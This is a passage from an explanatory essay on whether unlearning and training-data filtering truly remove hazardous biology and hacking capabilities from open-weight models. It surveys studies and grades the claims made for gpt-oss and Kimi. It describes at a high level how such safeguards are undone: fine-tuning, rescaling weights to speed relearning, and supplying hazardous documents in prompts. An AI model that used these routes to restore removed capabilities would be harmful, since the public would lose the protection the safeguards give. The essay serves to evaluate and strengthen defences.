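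*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) later found that conventional unlearning methods often weakened the reasoning of models that write out their steps before answering. RMU, one of these methods, also left clues to the removed answer in those steps, even when the final answer no longer revealed it. Repeated unlearning may add to the damage, since each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded.

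### What a test would have to examine

Barez and colleagues want a test of removal to examine three things:

1. whether a model can rebuild the capability by indirect means, as in the example of the exploit;
2. whether its remaining knowledge could combine to recreate a harmful capability;
3. whether the removal withstands deliberate attempts to reverse it.

The first two are hard to tell apart, and perfect deletion would not resolve either. Existing tests mostly do not address them. The criteria that Barez and colleagues collect from earlier work cover rephrased questions, side effects, computing requirements, privacy attacks and relearning, but not recombination. Bogen and colleagues object that WMDP's multiple-choice format does not allow open-ended reasoning with information from the user. Deeb and Roger's retraining test cannot detect recombination either, because it uses facts that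 are independent of one another.

No evaluator can try every route to a capability, so a failed attempt shows only that the routes tried did not work. An evaluator could still learn a lot by giving skilled people the whole task, along with ordinary tools and documents, and comparing how well they do using the original model, the unlearned model and no model. If the model is small enough, the evaluator could also test a version trained from scratch without the forget set. If people did as well with that version as with the original, better deletion of the same material would not remove the capability.

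## What a claim of removal must show when model weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers has safeguards besides unlearning. It can screen questions and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and replace the model if a fault appears. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe how publishing the weights takes these options away. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, retrain the model on whatever they like, and share copies that nobody can recall. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released later that year and downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

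Unlearning looks attractive for open-weight models because it changes the weights, so every copy carries the change, but users can change the weights too. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome. The useful question for an open-weight model is therefore how much work it takes to restore the knowledge.

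In "Open Problems", Barez and colleagues call relearning a significant challenge for open models and for private models that customers can fine-tune. They note that hazardous knowledge can return even after fine-tuning on a little harmless, unrelated data, so a user might undo the unlearning by accident. In the 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that once a model's weights are public, users can simply remove a filter, and recalling or repairing the model on a large scale becomes "difficult, if not impossible". Both passages are about how long safeguards last, and neither takes a side on whether developers should publish weights.

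### How much retraining unlearning withstands

Researchers often measure tamper resistance in steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues find that attackers can consistently undo leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

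This assessment supports the premise that removed knowledge often returns, but it isn't fully independent of Barez, because Casper is also an author of "Open Problems". Casper and colleagues allow that better methods may exist, such as ones that run for much longer or during pretraining. They also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply with any method applied after training.

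### Never teaching the knowledge

The main alternative is data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. They drew up a list of suspicious terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. In one version, they then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove from the final phase of training. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase and 9% in the final one. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

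They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models improved on the WMDP biology questions but still scored well below the unfiltered model. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects.

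In a press release from the University of Oxford, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This overstates the result, since the models learned something from the attack. The attack was also small, using about 0.05% as many tokens as the 550 billion in the original training. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would work on a much more knowledgeable model.

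O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was placed in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for specialist information better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model without specialist knowledge would get less from the same sources, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

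O'Brien (2026) has since written in a forum post that *Deep Ignorance* may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. In 2025 he thought a model with a search tool would add little, because attackers could search for themselves. He changed his mind after AI agents began to speed up his own work, even though he already knew how to program. He now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models.

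The 2026 survey by Barez and his co-authors reports the result of *Deep Ignorance* favourably and names two limits, the expense of training and the model's access to outside documents. Filtering the training data adds little to the cost of a new model, but a company that has already trained its model would have to retrain it from scratch.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole fields of science, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, citing "Open Problems".

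### Suppression during pretraining and distillation

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer can add to the resistance that filtering provides. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and first removed the most medical documents, 20% of the training text. Then, throughout pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step of gradient ascent, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

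To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research, until it predicted held-out PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took for the smallest and largest models. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. The researchers applied RMU to a model trained on filtered data.

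| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters | Compared with document filtering (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 1.0 times |
| RMU after filtering | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU's stayed small. The side effects were modest. In the larger model, DETER harmed knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, slightly more than filtering did but about half as much as RMU.

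The twentyfold gain starts from a very low base. Two million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the larger model's pretraining data, so an attacker with a modest collection of medical papers could still reach the target. Filtering alone was overcome after 100,000 tokens here, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged after 300 million, probably because the measures differ. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their content. On medical questions, DETER's larger model still scored below the document-filtered model at the end of a longer attack, but level with the token-filtered one. A figure for tamper resistance is therefore of little use unless the test that produced it is also reported.

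Distillation lets a developer use unlearning without keeping the old weights. The developer first applies unlearning to a model, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. Because the new model is trained only on those outputs, it does not necessarily inherit knowledge that remains in the old weights but does not appear in the outputs. Researchers tested this with a teacher model that had never learned the target subject, training two student models until both matched its outputs almost exactly. The student that started from weights already containing knowledge of the subject relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

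Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so some could add unlearning at that point. But the new model still needs a lot of training, which gives up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive. It can also learn anything the old model still reveals.

### Why missing knowledge may still be quick to learn

All these methods assume that a model with less of the target knowledge will take longer to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this assumption cannot support a guarantee. They measure removal by mutual information, as Deeb and Roger do in their strict definition. Even if a released model carries no information about the withheld data and its internal activity reveals nothing about the right answers, this alone does not guarantee that relearning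 will take more than one step.

How fast a model learns also depends on what else it knows and how its weights are arranged. A model that has read about every cake except walnut cake has learned nothing from walnut cake recipes, but a single one might be enough to teach it. Different sets of weights can produce the same abilities, so an attacker can rescale some of a model's weights to make fine-tuning faster without changing any of its answers.

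Rosati and colleagues did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then fine-tuned them for 293 steps. They scored the models on WMDP biology questions used in the attack and on others held out from it. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
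| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

From this they conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights were arranged. Their own figures are less decisive. Rescaling closed the whole gap on questions used in the attack, which a model can memorise, but only about three-fifths of the gap on held-out questions. They also compared a filtered model that they had sped up with an unfiltered one that they had not, though an attacker could try to speed up either. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Elsewhere in the paper they more fairly limit the finding to "these runs and budget".

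The proof does not depend on that experiment. Rosati and colleagues describe it as limiting certification, not the usefulness of unlearning or filtering, either of which may slow an attacker in practice. A developer who has shown that the knowledge is gone still has to test how quickly someone can restore it.

### Four meanings of "removed"

A developer's claim to have removed a capability can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The table lists that evidence for a model with public weights. All the tests should run with external filters switched off.

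| What the claim means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model does not show the capability when asked. | Low scores on direct and rephrased questions and on practical tasks, next to the scores of the same model without the removal. |
| The model does not show it under determined testing. | Failed attempts by skilled testers who use jailbreaks, worked examples and automatically optimised prompts, and who intervene in the model's internal activity. |
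| It stays absent after a stated amount of retraining. | Fine-tuning by people outside the developer's team, with several methods, settings and rescaled weights. The report should give the data, steps and cost, and compare the result with a model that had no removal. |
| The model cannot rebuild it from other knowledge or from documents. | Trials of the whole task with search, tools and relevant documents, before and after retraining, compared with the original model. |

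The amount of retraining in a test matters as much as the result. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and say it is unclear whether the need to get the data would hold attackers back. A claim of removal therefore needs to report what the retraining steps cost and how hard the data are to find, as well as the number of steps. Casper and colleagues also list ways of tampering that most tests ignore, such as merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision.

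A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail the next. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are good evidence that hazardous knowledge stays absent after a stated amount of retraining on biology texts, at least for the original arrangement of weights. They fail the claim about documents because they could use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. PISCES fails an earlier claim, because retraining on data that didn't contain the answers brought back much of what it had erased.

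### Grading a developer's statement

In its model card for gpt-oss, which describes the models' training and tests, OpenAI says that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially for hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, reusing filters from GPT-4o. This describes the filtering but not its effect on the model, so by itself it supports none of the four claims. A reader would need to know how much text the filters removed and how an unfiltered version of the model performed. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out such details, and report that OpenAI's researchers found the filtering ineffective.

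The card has better evidence on the related question of whether fine-tuning could make the model dangerous. OpenAI found that the standard gpt-oss-120b did not reach its threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking or in AI self-improvement. It then fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still fell short of "High". According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the biology training included web browsing, so the test also covered some help from outside documents. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold.

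METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. The review had a narrow scope because OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

| Claim | Grade for gpt-oss on biology |
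|---|---|
| Not shown when asked | Not established. The model scored below a danger threshold, which allows for considerable knowledge. |
| Not shown under determined testing | Not established. OpenAI tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities, but reported that they stayed below the threshold, not that they were absent. |
| Absent after stated retraining | Not established as removal. There is good evidence that the retrained model stayed below "High" in August 2025. |
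| Cannot be rebuilt | Not established. Web browsing tested one route, with the models and tools of the time. |

OpenAI did not claim to have removed the capability, so these grades do not mean that it misled anyone. Its evidence supports the claim that gpt-oss stayed below a particular danger threshold even after strong retraining. For a decision about release, that may be more useful than a claim of removal. But it does not show whether filtering contributed, and the copies will remain in use as attackers' tools improve.

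A newer case involves a capability that is harder to separate from useful knowledge. In October 2026, before a planned release of the weights, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training text and the practice environments. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor.

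Moonshot published the comparison that the gpt-oss passage lacks. It rules out even the weakest claim of removal, because the model still shows the capability when asked. Both scores are for models as Moonshot trained them, so they don't show how much of the remaining difference a user could recover by fine-tuning.
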